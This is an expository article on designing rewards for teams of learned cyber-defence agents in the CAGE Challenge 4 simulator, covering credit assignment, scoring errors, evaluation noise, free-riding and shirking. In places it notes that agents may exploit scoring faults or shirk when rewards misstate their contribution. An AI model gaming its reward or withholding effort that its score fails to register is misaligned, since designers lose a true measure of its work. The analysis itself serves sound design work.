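# Rewarding individual agents for network-wide protection: credit assignment in populations of defensive agents

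## Defensive agents, their scores and how selection acts on them

A *defensive agent* is a program that monitors part of a computer network and takes protective actions there, such as blocking traffic or restoring a machine from a clean copy. Organisations already automate some of this work with playbooks, fixed rules that isolate or reinstall a machine when an alert matches a known pattern. Research on autonomous cyber defence aims to replace these rules with a *policy*, a function that maps the agent's observations to its next action, and to find a good policy by trial and error instead of writing it by hand.

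Training agents by trial and error requires a score. When one agent guards a network, its score can be how well the network fared. When several agents guard it, the training process has to score each agent, even though the network has only one overall level of protection. The agents learn to do whatever raises their scores, so a badly chosen score can reward an agent for relying on its neighbours' work instead of contributing.

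Designers accept this complication mainly because a single defender does not scale. *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, 2025) gives scalability in large enterprise networks as the chief limitation of the single learned agent. Each added machine gives the agent several more actions to choose between. Large networks also tend to be divided internally, so a program in one part cannot see or act in another.

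### A network with five defenders

One example is *CAGE Challenge 4*, a public competition that The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP) ran from February to May 2024. TTCP is a defence research partnership between Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Researchers still use the competition's simulator to compare defenders. In its scenario, a country coordinates drone patrols from a military base, and a hostile neighbour attacks the base's computers to disrupt the patrols.

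The simulated network has eight zones. Two deployed networks, A and B, each contain a restricted zone and an operational zone. A headquarters network contains three zones (public access, administration and offices), and a contractor network contains one zone, which controls the drones. Four defensive agents each guard one zone in the deployed networks, a fifth guards all three headquarters zones, and no agent guards the contractor network. Each zone holds between one and six servers and between three and ten user machines, and the numbers change from one *episode*, a simulated run of 500 steps, to the next. A defender receives alerts only from the zone or zones it guards. It learns about the rest of the network from the mission phase, the firewall settings and 8-bit messages from the other defenders.

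Every machine also has a simulated user, which either works locally or tries to reach a service on the network. Users sometimes set off false alerts, and occasionally one opens a phishing email and lets the attacker in. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) explains that without simulated users, a defender may learn a policy that keeps attackers out but badly disrupts normal traffic.

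The attacker follows a script with some randomness. It starts on a machine in the contractor network, finds other machines, scans their services, exploits one of them to get ordinary user access, and then escalates to root (full administrative control). From there it can degrade the users' work or stop a service. The defenders can remove it from their own zones but never from the contractor network, so the threat lasts for the whole episode.

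The defenders have a short list of actions:

| Action | Effect | Steps | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Reports suspicious connections and processes; runs by default | 1 | None |
| Analyse | Searches one machine for malware | 2 | Time |
| Deploy decoy | Sets up a fake service, which exposes an attacker that touches it | 2 | Time |
| Remove | Stops malicious processes; fails against an attacker with root | 3 | Time |
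| Restore | Returns a machine to a known good state, evicting even an attacker with root | 5 | One point, time, and penalties for users who cannot work meanwhile |
| Block traffic | Closes the firewall between two zones | 1 | Penalties for users who needed the connection |
| Allow traffic | Reopens the firewall | 1 | Renewed exposure |

An agent cannot begin a new action until the current one finishes, so a defender that restores a machine can do nothing else for five steps. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) reports the one-point penalty for Restore from an audit of the simulator; TTCP's published penalty tables omit it.

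### From events on the network to a number

The *collective score*, written G, is one number for how well the whole network was protected, net of the cost of defending it. An earlier competition in the same series, CAGE Challenge 2, had a single defender and a score short enough to write on one line. Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, give the reward at each time step as

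R = −0.1(h − 1) − s − r − 10m

Here h is the number of user machines on which the attacker has root, and s is the number of servers on which it does. r is 1 if the defender carried out a Restore, and m is 1 if the attacker disrupted the main operational server; otherwise each is 0. The "− 1" in the bracket leaves out one machine that the attacker holds from the start and cannot lose. With these weights, a Restore lowers the score as much as leaving one server in the attacker's hands for one step, so on this formula alone it raises the total if it spares a server more than one step of compromise. The best possible total is zero, which is possible only if the attacker gains nothing and the defender restores nothing.

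The score in CAGE Challenge 4 also starts at zero and can only fall, but the penalties are mostly for what the users lose. In the first phase of the mission, the team loses 1 point when a user in any defended zone cannot do local work. When the mission in deployed network A begins, the team loses 10 points for the same failure in Operational Zone A and 10 for each disruption by the attacker there. G is the sum of these penalties and the Restore penalties over the episode. Rice and colleagues put the score for doing nothing at about −6,593.

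A *local score* is computed only from what happens in one agent's part of the network. For the defender of Operational Zone A, it would count only the failed work and disruptions in that zone. Under a *shared reward*, every agent in the team receives the same collective score. CAGE Challenge 4 uses a shared reward. In *Collaborative Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defense* (2026), Rigoni, Cunha and colleagues built a local alternative in which each agent's reward depends on its own actions and the state of its own subnet, while the team's total stays the same.

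The two schemes can reward the same work very differently. In the first phase, the communication policy links Operational Zone A only to Restricted Zone A, so an intruder that starts outside and keeps to permitted routes must pass through the restricted zone to reach the operational one. If the restricted zone's defender evicts the intruder in time, the team avoids a series of 10-point penalties in the operational zone when the mission starts. The restricted zone's local score doesn't reflect these avoided penalties, while the shared reward combines them with the effects of everything the other four defenders, the users and the attacker did over the same 500 steps.

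*Credit assignment* is the task of working out how much each agent contributed to a collective result. A shared reward does not do this. If a team of five finishes on −191, each member receives −191, even one that did nothing during the episode. As Rigoni and colleagues explain, an agent that learns from a global reward has trouble telling whether its own actions or another agent's produced the result. A local score does assign credit, but by location, and a protective action often benefits a different part of the network.

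### How a score changes the agents

Two families of methods use scores to improve policies. One is evolutionary search, which evaluates, selects, copies and varies a population of policies in each generation. For example, with a population of 100 policies, the designer puts them into teams of five, runs the teams through simulated episodes and gives each policy a *fitness*, the number that determines how many copies of it enter the next generation. The designer then selects the best 20 policies and replaces the population with five copies of each. Small random changes to the copies' parameters produce new policies to evaluate. Most of these changes are harmful or have no effect, but the few useful ones spread over many generations.

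Other selection rules favor high scorers less strongly. If copies are proportional to fitness, a policy that scores 12 gets 1.2 times as many copies as one that scores 10. The designer may also compare and copy whole teams rather than individual policies, a choice called the *level of selection*. Under any of these rules, only differences in fitness matter. When all 100 policies have the same fitness, selection favors none of them, however good or bad they are, and the population drifts at random.

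A policy's score also depends on luck, since the policy may get strong teammates or an easy network. When Rice and colleagues repeatedly ran one published set of defenders through the same 100 scenarios, changing only the random draws the policies use to choose actions, the average score still varied by as much as 14.9 points. A designer who selects on small score differences will therefore copy some policies that were only lucky.

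Reinforcement learning (RL) adjusts a single policy and needs no population or copying. King, Bowman and Huang (2025), in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained five separate policies for CAGE Challenge 4, one for each defender's position. They repeatedly ran 100 episodes and then updated the policy's weights. The update makes an action more likely if the rewards after it were higher than a second network had predicted, and less likely if they were lower. An evolutionary search usually reduces an episode to one total, whereas RL can use the reward at every step and so has a better chance of connecting a result with the action that led to it. This helps identify which steps deserve credit, but it doesn't settle which of the five agents does, because all five were acting at every step.

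Evolution and RL also judge an agent's score against different standards. An evolving agent gets more copies when it scores higher than the other agents in its population, so it benefits as much from a fall in their scores as from a rise in its own. An RL agent's reward is compared with a prediction of that reward, so the agent gains nothing when a neighbour does badly unless the reward formula includes that neighbour. Both methods make behaviour more common when a high score follows it, and in both the designer controls the outcome mainly by choosing how behaviour is scored.

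Both methods take a lot of computing time. Rigoni and colleagues report about 30 hours for one training run on a laptop processor, most of it spent simulating the network. A defensive agent can also run on a general language model with no training on the task. Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025) showed this for CAGE Challenge 4 in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*. Their test runs took about 104 times as long with a team on GPT-4o-mini, a small model of the time, as with a team of trained policies. That slowdown matters a great deal when evaluating a population over thousands of episodes.

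### How far the field has got

Training by either method requires letting attackers succeed repeatedly, which no operator would allow on a working network, so agents learn in simulators, and nearly all testing happens there too. Rice and colleagues know of no defender in production whose response policy came from reinforcement learning, and they say the evidence for such defenders comes almost entirely from simulators and small testbeds. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) is one of the exceptions. Its agents trained in a simulator and then faced attacks in a cyber range, a separate network built for exercises. Most of the earlier work it surveys tested agents only in simulators.

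Policies perform worse outside the simulator they were trained in. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) cites transfer experiments in which success rates fell as low as 66 percent when policies moved from simulation to emulation, where real software runs on virtual machines. Training in a low-fidelity simulator takes little compute, but the policy may come to depend on a quirk of the simulator that no real network shares.

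Inside the simulator, learned defenders do far better than no defence, which scores −6,593. Rice and colleagues re-ran the two that other researchers use as reference points. KEEP, the system of King and colleagues, scored about −191, and H-MARL Expert, which divides the job among several sub-policies, scored about −131. These results are less impressive against hand-written rules. KEEP came fifth in the 2024 competition and was the best entry that did not rely on such rules. Rigoni and colleagues found that their own trained agents were still analysing machines on which the attacker already had root, when the useful response was to restore them, and judged the policies not yet fit for real deployment. I would use these scores to compare rewards or training methods under the same conditions, but not to predict how a defender would do on a live network.

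### Ten subnets and an inspection

CAGE Challenge 4 is too complex for anyone to calculate by hand what a reward will encourage, so this section uses a simpler example with invented numbers. Ten agents guard ten subnets, one each. If no agent runs an inspection, such as a thorough search for an intruder's tools, every subnet scores 10. An inspection lowers the agent's score by 1 and prevents losses totaling 3 across the network. Because an intruder would have spread through the whole network, each of the ten subnets, including the inspector's own, is better off by 0.3.

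Let k be the number of agents that inspect. An agent's local score is then

- 10 + 0.3k − 1 if it inspects,
- 10 + 0.3k if it does not.

The collective score, G, is the sum of the ten local scores. The ten subnets start with a total of 100 points. Each inspection adds 3 points by preventing losses and deducts 1 for carrying it out, so after k inspections G = 100 + 2k. If nobody inspects, each agent scores 10 and G is 100. If all ten inspect, each scores 10 + 3 − 1 = 12 and G is 120. The example assumes that each inspection prevents its own 3 points of loss however many others take place, which real inspections would not always do.

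The network does best with ten inspections, and every agent scores higher then than when nobody inspects. Will a process that keeps and copies the agents with the highest local scores lead to ten inspections? If not, what score should the designer give each agent instead?

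## Writing the collective score and checking what it measures

The designer has to get G right before dividing it, because an error in G carries over to the agents' rewards whether they all receive G, split it, or receive the difference between two values of it. Suppose the designer of the ten-subnet example overestimates the burden of an inspection and deducts 4 points for it instead of 1. Then G = 100 + 3k − 4k = 100 − k, which is highest when nobody inspects. Even a perfect credit scheme would train all ten agents to stop inspecting, although each inspection still leaves the network 2 points better off.

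An error that is the same in every episode does much less harm than one that changes with the agents' behaviour. If G is always 50 points too high, the policies keep their ranking, and the 50 points cancel when one score is subtracted from another. The extra points do matter when policies are copied in proportion to fitness. Scores of 12 and 10 become 62 and 60, so the better policy gets only 1.03 times as many copies as the other, instead of 1.2. The CAGE scores never rise above zero, so policies cannot be copied in proportion to them, and a designer who evolves agents on these scores would do better to select by rank.

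### Which losses count, and at what price

A collective score has to put the attacker's gains and the users' inconvenience on one scale. CAGE Challenge 2 mainly penalizes the attacker's access to machines. Its formula doesn't measure users' lost work directly, but uses a flat penalty of one point per Restore as a proxy. CAGE Challenge 4 mainly penalizes failed work and disruption, so the team loses almost no points when an intruder stays on a machine without disrupting anything. That suits a scenario in which the attacker wants to stop drone patrols, but it would be a poor score for a network whose owner fears file theft.

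Any set of penalties implies trade-offs between outcomes, and some of them look strange. In CAGE Challenge 2, one Restore carries the same penalty as leaving the attacker on a user machine for ten steps. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, also point out that the defender loses one point per step while the attacker controls the main operational server, the same as for an ordinary enterprise server, even though an attacker on the operational server is one move from a 10-point disruption. Agents trained with these penalties made about 86 Restores in a 100-step episode, 57 of them on enterprise machines and only 16 on user machines, which the attacker starts on and has to pass through.

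The scale of the penalties can matter even when the exchange rates between them stay the same. In *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023) retrained the winning agent of CAGE Challenge 2 with altered penalties, 15 times for each version, and evaluated every agent on the original score. Against an attacker that explores each subnet thoroughly before moving on, agents trained with the original penalties averaged −17.0 over 100 steps. Making the larger penalties ten times heavier, while leaving the smallest one unchanged, gave −42.2. Dividing every penalty by ten gave −43.7, although this changes neither the exchange rates nor the ranking of policies. Against an attacker that heads straight for the operational server, none of the versions differed significantly from the original. Shrinking every penalty hurts performance because the learning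 algorithm gets too weak a signal from small rewards. An evolutionary search that selects by rank would not be affected by this change, but it would still be affected by any error in the exchange rates.

### Sparse and dense rewards

A *dense* reward combines many penalties and incentives, so the agent gets feedback at almost every step, while a *sparse* reward gives points only when one specified outcome holds. Dense rewards are standard in cyber defence simulators because of this frequent feedback, but each added term is another value that the designer may get wrong.

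Bates and colleagues compared the two kinds in simulators with a single defender. In Yawning Titan, an abstract simulator, they joined between 2 and 50 machines in a line and used an attacker that strikes on 90 percent of steps and always succeeds. They also used MiniCAGE, a corrected version of CAGE Challenge 2 with 13 machines. They trained 25 agents for each configuration and tested each one over 1,000 episodes. The table gives the average number of machines the attacker held, so lower is better.

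| Reward | Points per step in Yawning Titan | Yawning Titan | MiniCAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if the attacker holds no machine | 2.69 | 1.29 |
| Sparse positive-negative | +1 if it holds none, −1 if it holds all | 2.00 | 1.35 |
| Sparse negative | −1 if it holds all | 10.29 | 2.77 |
| Dense negative | −1 for each machine it holds | 6.29 | Not tested |
| Dense with action penalties | As above, minus charges for actions | 6.21 | 1.41 |

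The MiniCAGE versions differ slightly. Their positive reward accounts for the user machine that the attacker can never lose, and their negative reward applies when the attacker disrupts the operational server. The last row is the standard CAGE Challenge 2 score.

The advantage of the sparse positive rewards was largest in big networks. With 50 machines and an attacker that moved first in each step, all 25 agents trained on either sparse positive reward found the best possible policy, and none of those trained on a dense reward did. Random timing made the task much harder. The attacker held an average of 27 machines against the sparse positive agents, 18 against the positive-negative agents, and 31 to 33 against the rest.

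These rewards are sparse because only one condition earns points, but an agent can meet that condition often. Each episode starts with a clean or nearly clean network, so the agent collects points from the beginning and gets more as it improves. With the sparse negative reward, however, the penalty disappears once the defender can prevent a total loss, and the agent has nothing left to learn from. The positive sign itself does not explain the difference. In a network of 10 machines, subtracting one point from the sparse positive reward at every step changed the results only a little, and a dense reward of +1 per clean machine did about as well as the dense penalty.

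In MiniCAGE the case for sparse rewards is weaker than the averages suggest, because the count treats every machine as equally important. The attacker disrupted the operational server 0.28 times per episode against the sparse positive agents and 0.03 times against those trained on the standard score. An operator who cares mostly about that server would choose the dense reward. The agents trained on the standard score also did better on it, with a mean of −0.99 per step compared with −1.37, although the sparse positive agents had the better median.

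The count also ignores how much defensive actions disrupt service. In MiniCAGE, the sparse positive agents restored machines about 66 times per episode, compared with 86 for the agents penalised for each Restore, and Bates and colleagues take this as a sign that explicit penalties may be unnecessary. But in Yawning Titan, when the attacker moved first, the sparse positive agents restored a machine on every one of the 100 steps. Neither their reward nor the count registers interrupted service, so the agents had no incentive to restore less, but no organisation could work on such a network. A sparse reward for real use would need to include service in its condition, for example by giving one point for each step in which the attacker holds no machine and the users can do their work.

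The same episodes show that the score depends on when it is measured. Simulators usually let the attacker move, then the defender, and calculate the reward at the end of the step. If the attacker takes a third machine and the defender immediately restores it, the reward reflects only two compromised machines. Bates and colleagues therefore counted the largest number of machines compromised at any point in the step. Under the ordinary reward, the agents that restored constantly scored 100 out of 100, even though the attacker had briefly held a machine in nine steps out of ten.

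Teams face a further difficulty that these single-defender tests could not show. Suppose five agents each independently keep their own zone clean half the time. All five zones are clean in only 1 step in 32, so agents rarely earn a point for a clean network early in training. An agent that improves its own zone benefits only when the other four zones are clean, which is 1 step in 16. Giving a point for each clean zone would reward agents more often, but it would return to a dense reward that values all zones equally.

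### A charge on every Restore

The unlisted one-point Restore penalty in CAGE Challenge 4 shows how much a single term can distort a score. Rice and colleagues re-ran KEEP and H-MARL Expert, came within 2.4 points of the published scores, and counted each team's Restores. KEEP makes about 77 per episode, and the penalties account for 41.4 percent of its loss. H-MARL makes about 37, which account for 27.3 percent. When both defenders faced the same 100 scenarios, H-MARL finished 50.89 points ahead, and 40.3 of those points came from the difference in Restore penalties. The gap therefore mostly reflects how often each team restores machines rather than how well it protects the network.

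A comment in the simulator's code describes the charge as a flat penalty for the machine's downtime. The score already deducts points when users cannot work during a Restore, so the team loses points twice for some of the same downtime.

The penalty also applies to Restores that never happen. If an agent sends an action while its previous one is still running, the simulator discards the new action without an error message but still deducts a point if it was a Restore. The observation described in TTCP's documentation for competitors does not include whether the agent is busy. KEEP and H-MARL avoid the problem because their developers added code that checks this. When Rice and colleagues switched off H-MARL's check, it sent about 146 extra Restores per episode and lost an additional 145.98 points, more than its entire normal loss. The simulator carried out the same actions with and without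 the check in all 100 episodes, so two teams that protect the network in exactly the same way can differ by 146 points.

Under such a penalty, an agent that keeps sending Restore until the machine is clean loses five points for one five-step Restore. To avoid this, it would have to remember how long each action takes and wait, which probably requires several coordinated changes to the policy. A mutation that makes Restore less likely reduces the loss immediately. Selection may therefore make the population less likely to restore machines long before its agents learn to wait. Under a shared reward, a wasteful agent's four teammates lose points too.

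The one-point penalty for each completed Restore creates a similar bias. Only 45.6 percent of KEEP's Restores were on a machine that the attacker held just before the Restore finished. Each of those Restores therefore has to save about 2.2 points (1 ÷ 0.456) to offset the penalties, even ignoring the interruption to users. If one point is too large a penalty, selection will favour teams that leave some intruders in place.

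Rice and colleagues also built a defender that selection would wrongly reject. They gave KEEP a supervisor, a simple rule that received a list of the machines the attacker held and ordered Restores on them. The supervised team sent about 402 orders per episode, of which about 74 ran, and it finished 333 points behind KEEP alone. Without the charges, it would have been 31 points ahead. When the rule waited for an agent to be free before sending an order, the simulator carried out the same actions, and the deficit shrank to 5.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

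Training under the charge did not quickly teach agents to wait. Rice and colleagues trained KEEP with and without its check in four pairs of runs, with both runs in a pair starting from identical untrained networks. The agents trained without the check were ahead after 100 updates but behind from 200 updates on. After 400 updates, they still sent about 152 Restores per episode to busy agents. Even when the check was switched on for testing, they scored 250 points worse than the agents trained with it. These results can't be attributed to the charge alone, because removing the check also changed which steps the algorithm learned from and which decision received each reward.

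A better rule would penalize only actions that run, signal to the agent when it is busy, and reserve flat penalties for harms that the simulator does not model elsewhere. Faults that give agents points are more dangerous than this one, which takes points away, because several agents can learn to exploit them together.

### Selecting lucky agents

Even a correctly weighted score is only an estimate when it comes from a limited number of episodes. Rice and colleagues put the standard error of KEEP's 100-episode average at about 6.3 points, which is larger than the 4.65-point gap between the top two entries in the 2024 competition. They also ran KEEP repeatedly through the same scenarios. Differences between scenarios had a standard deviation of 21 points, while differences between runs of the same scenario had a standard deviation of 59 points and made up 88.9 percent of the variance. Runs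 of the same scenario can differ this much because an unlucky early draw in KEEP's choice of actions can change the rest of the run.

Noise of this size distorts selection when the designer compares many policies. Suppose 20 identical policies are each tested on 100 episodes, with independent, normally distributed errors. The largest of the 20 errors is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the winner appears 1.87 × 6.3 ≈ 12 points better than the average policy, an advantage its copies won't inherit. In the example with 100 policies, where the best 20 survive, the survivors would look about 9 points better than average even if all the policies were identical.

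Real differences between policies help, but much of the winner's apparent lead can still be noise. Suppose the policies' true averages have a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest-scoring of 20 policies will then appear about 13 points above average, but only 2.4 of those points are real. Running ten times as many episodes, 1,000 per policy, lowers the standard error to 2.0. The winner then appears 6.7 points above average, and 4.7 of those points are real, so progress per generation roughly doubles.

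The noise can be much worse. A few scenarios produce extremely variable results, and one episode that goes 700 points worse than usual lowers a 100-episode average by 7. Against an attacker that concentrated on disruption, the standard error rose to 32.4 points. With that much noise, the best of 20 identical policies would appear about 60 points better than average. Rice and colleagues found that the H-MARL run they had been using as their baseline against this attacker was the luckiest of six, 40 points above the average. In mixed teams, the teammates' behaviour adds further noise.

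### Reducing luck, and what it costs

The most reliable remedy is to run more episodes with fresh random draws. The standard error falls with the square root of the number of episodes, so halving it takes four times as many. If two policies truly differ by 5 points, the designer needs about 1,270 episodes of each for that gap to equal two standard errors. For 20 policies, that is about 25,000 episodes, or nearly 13 million simulated steps, in every generation.

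Paired seeds take less computation. The designer gives every policy the same scenarios, so that none gets an easier network. For KEEP this would remove only the smaller source of variation and reduce the standard error from 6.3 to about 5.9. Using the same random numbers for the policies' own choices helps only until two policies first act differently and their episodes diverge. The scenarios should also change from one generation to the next, or the population may adapt to that set. In a test on one training seed, a version of KEEP trained on a single network layout led at four checkpoints but finished 70 points behind a version trained on fresh layouts.

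When Rice and colleagues removed the policy's randomness by always taking its most probable action, KEEP's average fell from −187 to −552, and its scores varied much more between episodes. A designer who intends to deploy a randomized policy has to keep the randomness when evaluating it.

Re-evaluating only the winners puts the extra episodes where they matter most. Suppose the designer tests 20 policies on 100 episodes each, keeps the best five, runs each of these on 400 new episodes, and chooses by the new results alone. This takes 4,000 episodes, instead of the 10,000 needed to test all 20 on 500. If all the policies were identical, the final winner's apparent lead would fall from 12 points to just under 4. However, a good policy that has bad luck in the first round is eliminated. The winner's score also still tends to be slightly too high, so a published figure should come from another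 set of new episodes.

An agent's score also depends on chance during training. When Rice and colleagues trained KEEP with the same method from three random seeds, the finished agents' average scores ranged from −317 to −190. Comparing two reward schemes therefore requires several training runs of each, however carefully the designer evaluates the resulting agents.

### A checklist for accepting a collective score

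1. List every term of G from the simulator's code as well as its documentation. Then run short episodes in which the defender does nothing, restores one machine, or sends a Restore to a busy agent, and compare each total with a calculation on paper.
2. Write out the exchange rates, such as the number of steps of lost work that equal one Restore, and ask someone who runs such a network whether they would accept the trade.
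3. Check that each cost enters once. Keep a flat charge only for a cost that the simulator does not otherwise model.
4. Score some crude policies, such as restoring constantly or blocking all traffic. If one of them rivals a competent defender, G lacks a cost.
5. Record measures outside G: machines the attacker held at any moment, work the users lost, and Restores both sent and completed. Investigate if G improves while these get worse.
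6. Make sure the simulator can break G down by step and by zone, which many credit schemes need. The function meant to do this in CAGE Challenge 4 fails with an error, as Rice and colleagues found.
7. Run one unchanged policy several times on the same scenarios. If the spread is as large as the differences on which selection will act, add episodes before training.
8. Test against more than one attacker. KEEP lost about six times as much to the attacker that concentrated on disruption as to the standard one.
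9. Fix the version of the simulator and report it. After TTCP corrected two bugs in CAGE Challenge 2, the winning agent's score against one attacker went from −13.76 to −15.99 when Bates and colleagues retrained it.

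## Working out when agents will free-ride or shirk

Once G measures the right things, the designer can predict much of what a reward scheme will encourage before training. The designer picks one action, holds the other agents' behaviour fixed, and calculates how the action changes the agent's own reward and G. If one rises while the other falls, the scheme rewards the wrong behaviour.

In the ten-subnet example, an inspection changes the inspector's local score by 0.3 − 1 = −0.7 and G by +2. Neither figure depends on how many other agents inspect, so an agent trained on its local score always gets a higher score by staying idle.

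| Team | Inspector's local score | Idler's local score | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten inspectors | 12 | – | 120 |
| Nine inspectors, one idler | 11.7 | 12.7 | 118 |
| One inspector, nine idlers | 9.3 | 10.3 | 102 |
| Ten idlers | – | 10 | 100 |

The idler in the second row is *free-riding*, which means benefiting from protection that others provide. If selection copies the agents with the highest local scores, idlers spread until nobody inspects. Whether an agent gains by inspecting depends on the size of the network. If the same 3 points of benefit were split between only two subnets, an inspector would get back 1.5 points for the 1 point it spends and come out ahead. With three subnets it would break even, and with more than three it would lose.

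A shared reward removes the incentive to free-ride. Each agent receives G, so an agent that inspects raises its own reward by 2. But in a team of nine inspectors and one idler, all ten agents receive 118, so nothing within the team selects against the idler. This leaves room for *shirking*, which means withholding useful effort because the reward does not reflect its absence. An RL agent's reward falls by 2 when it stops inspecting, but the agent has to detect that fall among everything else that changes G. If G varied as much here as KEEP's scores do in CAGE Challenge 4, the agent would need about 7,900 episodes of working and as many of idling for the difference to equal two standard errors.

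### Absolute and relative gains

Selection can favour an idler even when inspecting would raise the idler's own score. Suppose each inspection prevents losses of 20 instead of 3, so that every subnet gains 2. Inspecting now adds 2 to the inspector's score and subtracts 1. If all ten agents inspect, each scores 29. If one stops, it scores 28 and the other nine score 27. Stopping lowers the idler's score by 1 but lowers each teammate's by 2, so the idler ends up a point ahead of them.

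An RL agent would learn to inspect in this case, since its reward is higher when it does. An evolutionary search that compares only these ten agents would copy the idler. The result changes when the ten agents are a random draw from a larger population. If the population contains N policies in random teams of n, an inspection is worth s to each subnet, and it costs the inspector c, then the inspectors' average lead over the idlers is

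s(N − n)/(N − 1) − c

With s = 2, c = 1 and teams of ten, inspectors' lead over idlers is −1 when the population is a single team, +0.05 with 20 policies and +0.82 with 100. The correction arises because an inspector cannot be its own teammate, so idlers have more inspectors as teammates on average, especially in a small population. A designer who evolves agents on local scores should therefore compare policies across many teams. A larger population doesn't help in the original example (s = 0.3), because an agent loses more by inspecting than it gains, however large N is.

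### How separate efforts combine

In the ten-subnet example the inspections simply add up, but other defensive tasks combine the agents' efforts differently, which changes who free-rides. The economist Jack Hirshleifer compared three ways of combining effort in 1983, and in the early 2000s Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied them to computer systems:

- *Total effort*: protection depends on the sum of the efforts, as when several agents search one large set of logs.
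- *Weakest link*: protection depends on the smallest effort, as when an intruder can enter through whichever zone has the poorest defence and reach all the others.
- *Best shot*: protection depends on the largest effort, as when several agents scan the same file and only the most thorough scan matters.

In Varian's model, agent i chooses an effort xᵢ at a cost of cᵢ per unit and receives a value vᵢ if the system works. Its expected payoff is P(F)vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ, where F is the combined effort and P(F) is the probability that the system works. Varian leaves P general. For a numerical example, let P(F) = 1 − e^(−F), let the system be worth 20 to agent A and 10 to agent B, and let effort cost each of them 1 per unit. An agent working alone then adds effort until the probability of failure falls to its cost divided by its value, 5 percent for A and 10 percent for B.

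The table compares the best joint plan with the *Nash equilibria*, where neither agent can gain by changing only its own effort. Training doesn't always reach an equilibrium, but equilibria are where agents that learn from their own payoffs can stop changing their behavior.

| Task | Equilibrium | Reliability | Best joint plan | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | A exerts 3.00, B nothing | 95% | 3.40 in total | 96.7% |
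| Weakest link | Both exert the same, anywhere from 0 to 2.30 | 0 to 90% | 2.71 each | 93.3% |
| Best shot | A exerts 3.00 and B nothing, or B exerts 2.30 and A nothing | 95% or 90% | 3.40 by one agent | 96.7% |

In the total-effort task, B would stop working once reliability reached 90 percent, and A's work has already raised it to 95 percent, so B does nothing. The agent with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work, even if another agent could do it at lower cost. Adding agents widens the gap between the equilibrium and the best plan. With ten identical agents that each value the system at 10, the equilibrium stays at 90 percent reliability, while the best plan reaches 99 percent.

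The order in which agents commit also affects reliability. If A can commit to doing nothing before B chooses, B supplies 2.30 units and A's payoff is 18. A would get only about 16 by doing the work itself, so it stays idle, and reliability drops from 95 to 90 percent. Varian shows that a total-effort system is never more reliable when agents move in turn than when they choose at the same time, and advises letting the agent with the lower benefit-cost ratio move first. Training order could have a similar effect on defensive agents, because if the designer freezes an idle policy and then trains its neighbours, they learn to cover for it.

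Free-riding disappears in the weakest-link task because neither agent can rely on the other's extra effort, but both may do too little. When neither is working, an agent that starts alone incurs the cost of its effort and protects nobody. A shared reward does not fix this, since that cost lowers G too. Varian also finds that if agents differ in cost, adding more of them makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because the agent with the highest cost sets the level of effort for all.

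Most networks probably fall between these pure cases. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), a correction to his original article, describes intermediate tasks in which every contribution counts but the smallest count most. According to *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes, 2007), these weaker-link tasks have only one equilibrium, whereas tasks in which the larger contributions count most typically have several. The best-shot row above is an example of the second kind. Varian treats best shot as equivalent to total effort, with A doing all the work, but here B can also end up as the only worker, because A would have to contribute 3.00 units of its own to raise reliability from 90 to 95 percent, an improvement worth only 1 point to it.

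Theory predicts the least free-riding in weakest-link tasks and the most in best-shot tasks, and experiments with people support this general pattern. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) reports strong confirmation for all three types of task when participants chose in turn, but only partial progress towards the theoretical ideal when they chose simultaneously. I expect learning programs to face similar incentives, but they may well reach different equilibria from people.

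### Efficient idleness

In a best-shot task, the best plan usually leaves some agents idle. Suppose two agents can each scan the same mail server. Each scan subtracts 1 point from G, and the first prevents a loss of 3 points. One scan therefore raises G by 2, but a second finds nothing new and lowers G by 1, so the team does best when only one agent scans. Low activity alone is not evidence of shirking.

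Whether an idle second agent is shirking depends on how reliable the scan is and how much loss a missed intruder would cause. If each scan independently finds the intruder 90 percent of the time, a second scan matters only in the 10 percent of cases where the first fails. With a loss of 3 points per missed intruder, the second scan prevents an average loss of 0.1 × 0.9 × 3 = 0.27 points, which is still less than the points lost by scanning. If the intruder would cause a loss of 30 points, the second scan prevents an average loss of 2.7 points, and an idle second agent is shirking.

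Cheng (2005) argues in *Redundancy and Reliability* that adding redundancy can make a system less reliable because each member relies on the others. A simple example, separate from Cheng's model, shows how. Suppose every agent loses 10 points if an intruder is missed, an agent loses 1 point by running a perfect scan, and all agents follow the same randomized policy. A single agent always scans. With two agents, each skips the scan 10 percent of the time at equilibrium, so both skip it 1 percent of the time. With ten agents, each skips it about 77 percent of the time, and nobody scans in 7.7 percent of cases. Assigning the scan to one agent would use fewer points on scanning than either group does and ensure that a scan always happens.

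### When one unprotected agent exposes the others

An agent's incentive to protect itself can also depend on whether its neighbours do. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) developed this idea with airlines that transfer bags to one another, then applied it to computer networks. In its example, an unprotected agent has a 20 percent chance of a direct loss of 1,000. An unprotected neighbour also has a 10 percent chance of passing a loss of 1,000 on to the agent. Protection costs 185 and prevents direct losses, but not losses from the neighbour. A second loss does no further damage. The table gives one agent's expected cost.

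| | Neighbour protected | Neighbour unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Agent protected | 185 | 285 |
| Agent unprotected | 200 | 280 |

Protection is worthwhile for an agent only if its neighbour is also protected. It is therefore an equilibrium for both agents to protect themselves, and also for neither to, although each agent's cost is 95 higher when neither does. In general, if a direct loss L has probability p, contagion has probability q and protection costs c, both equilibria exist when c is between pL(1 − q) and pL, which here are 180 and 200.

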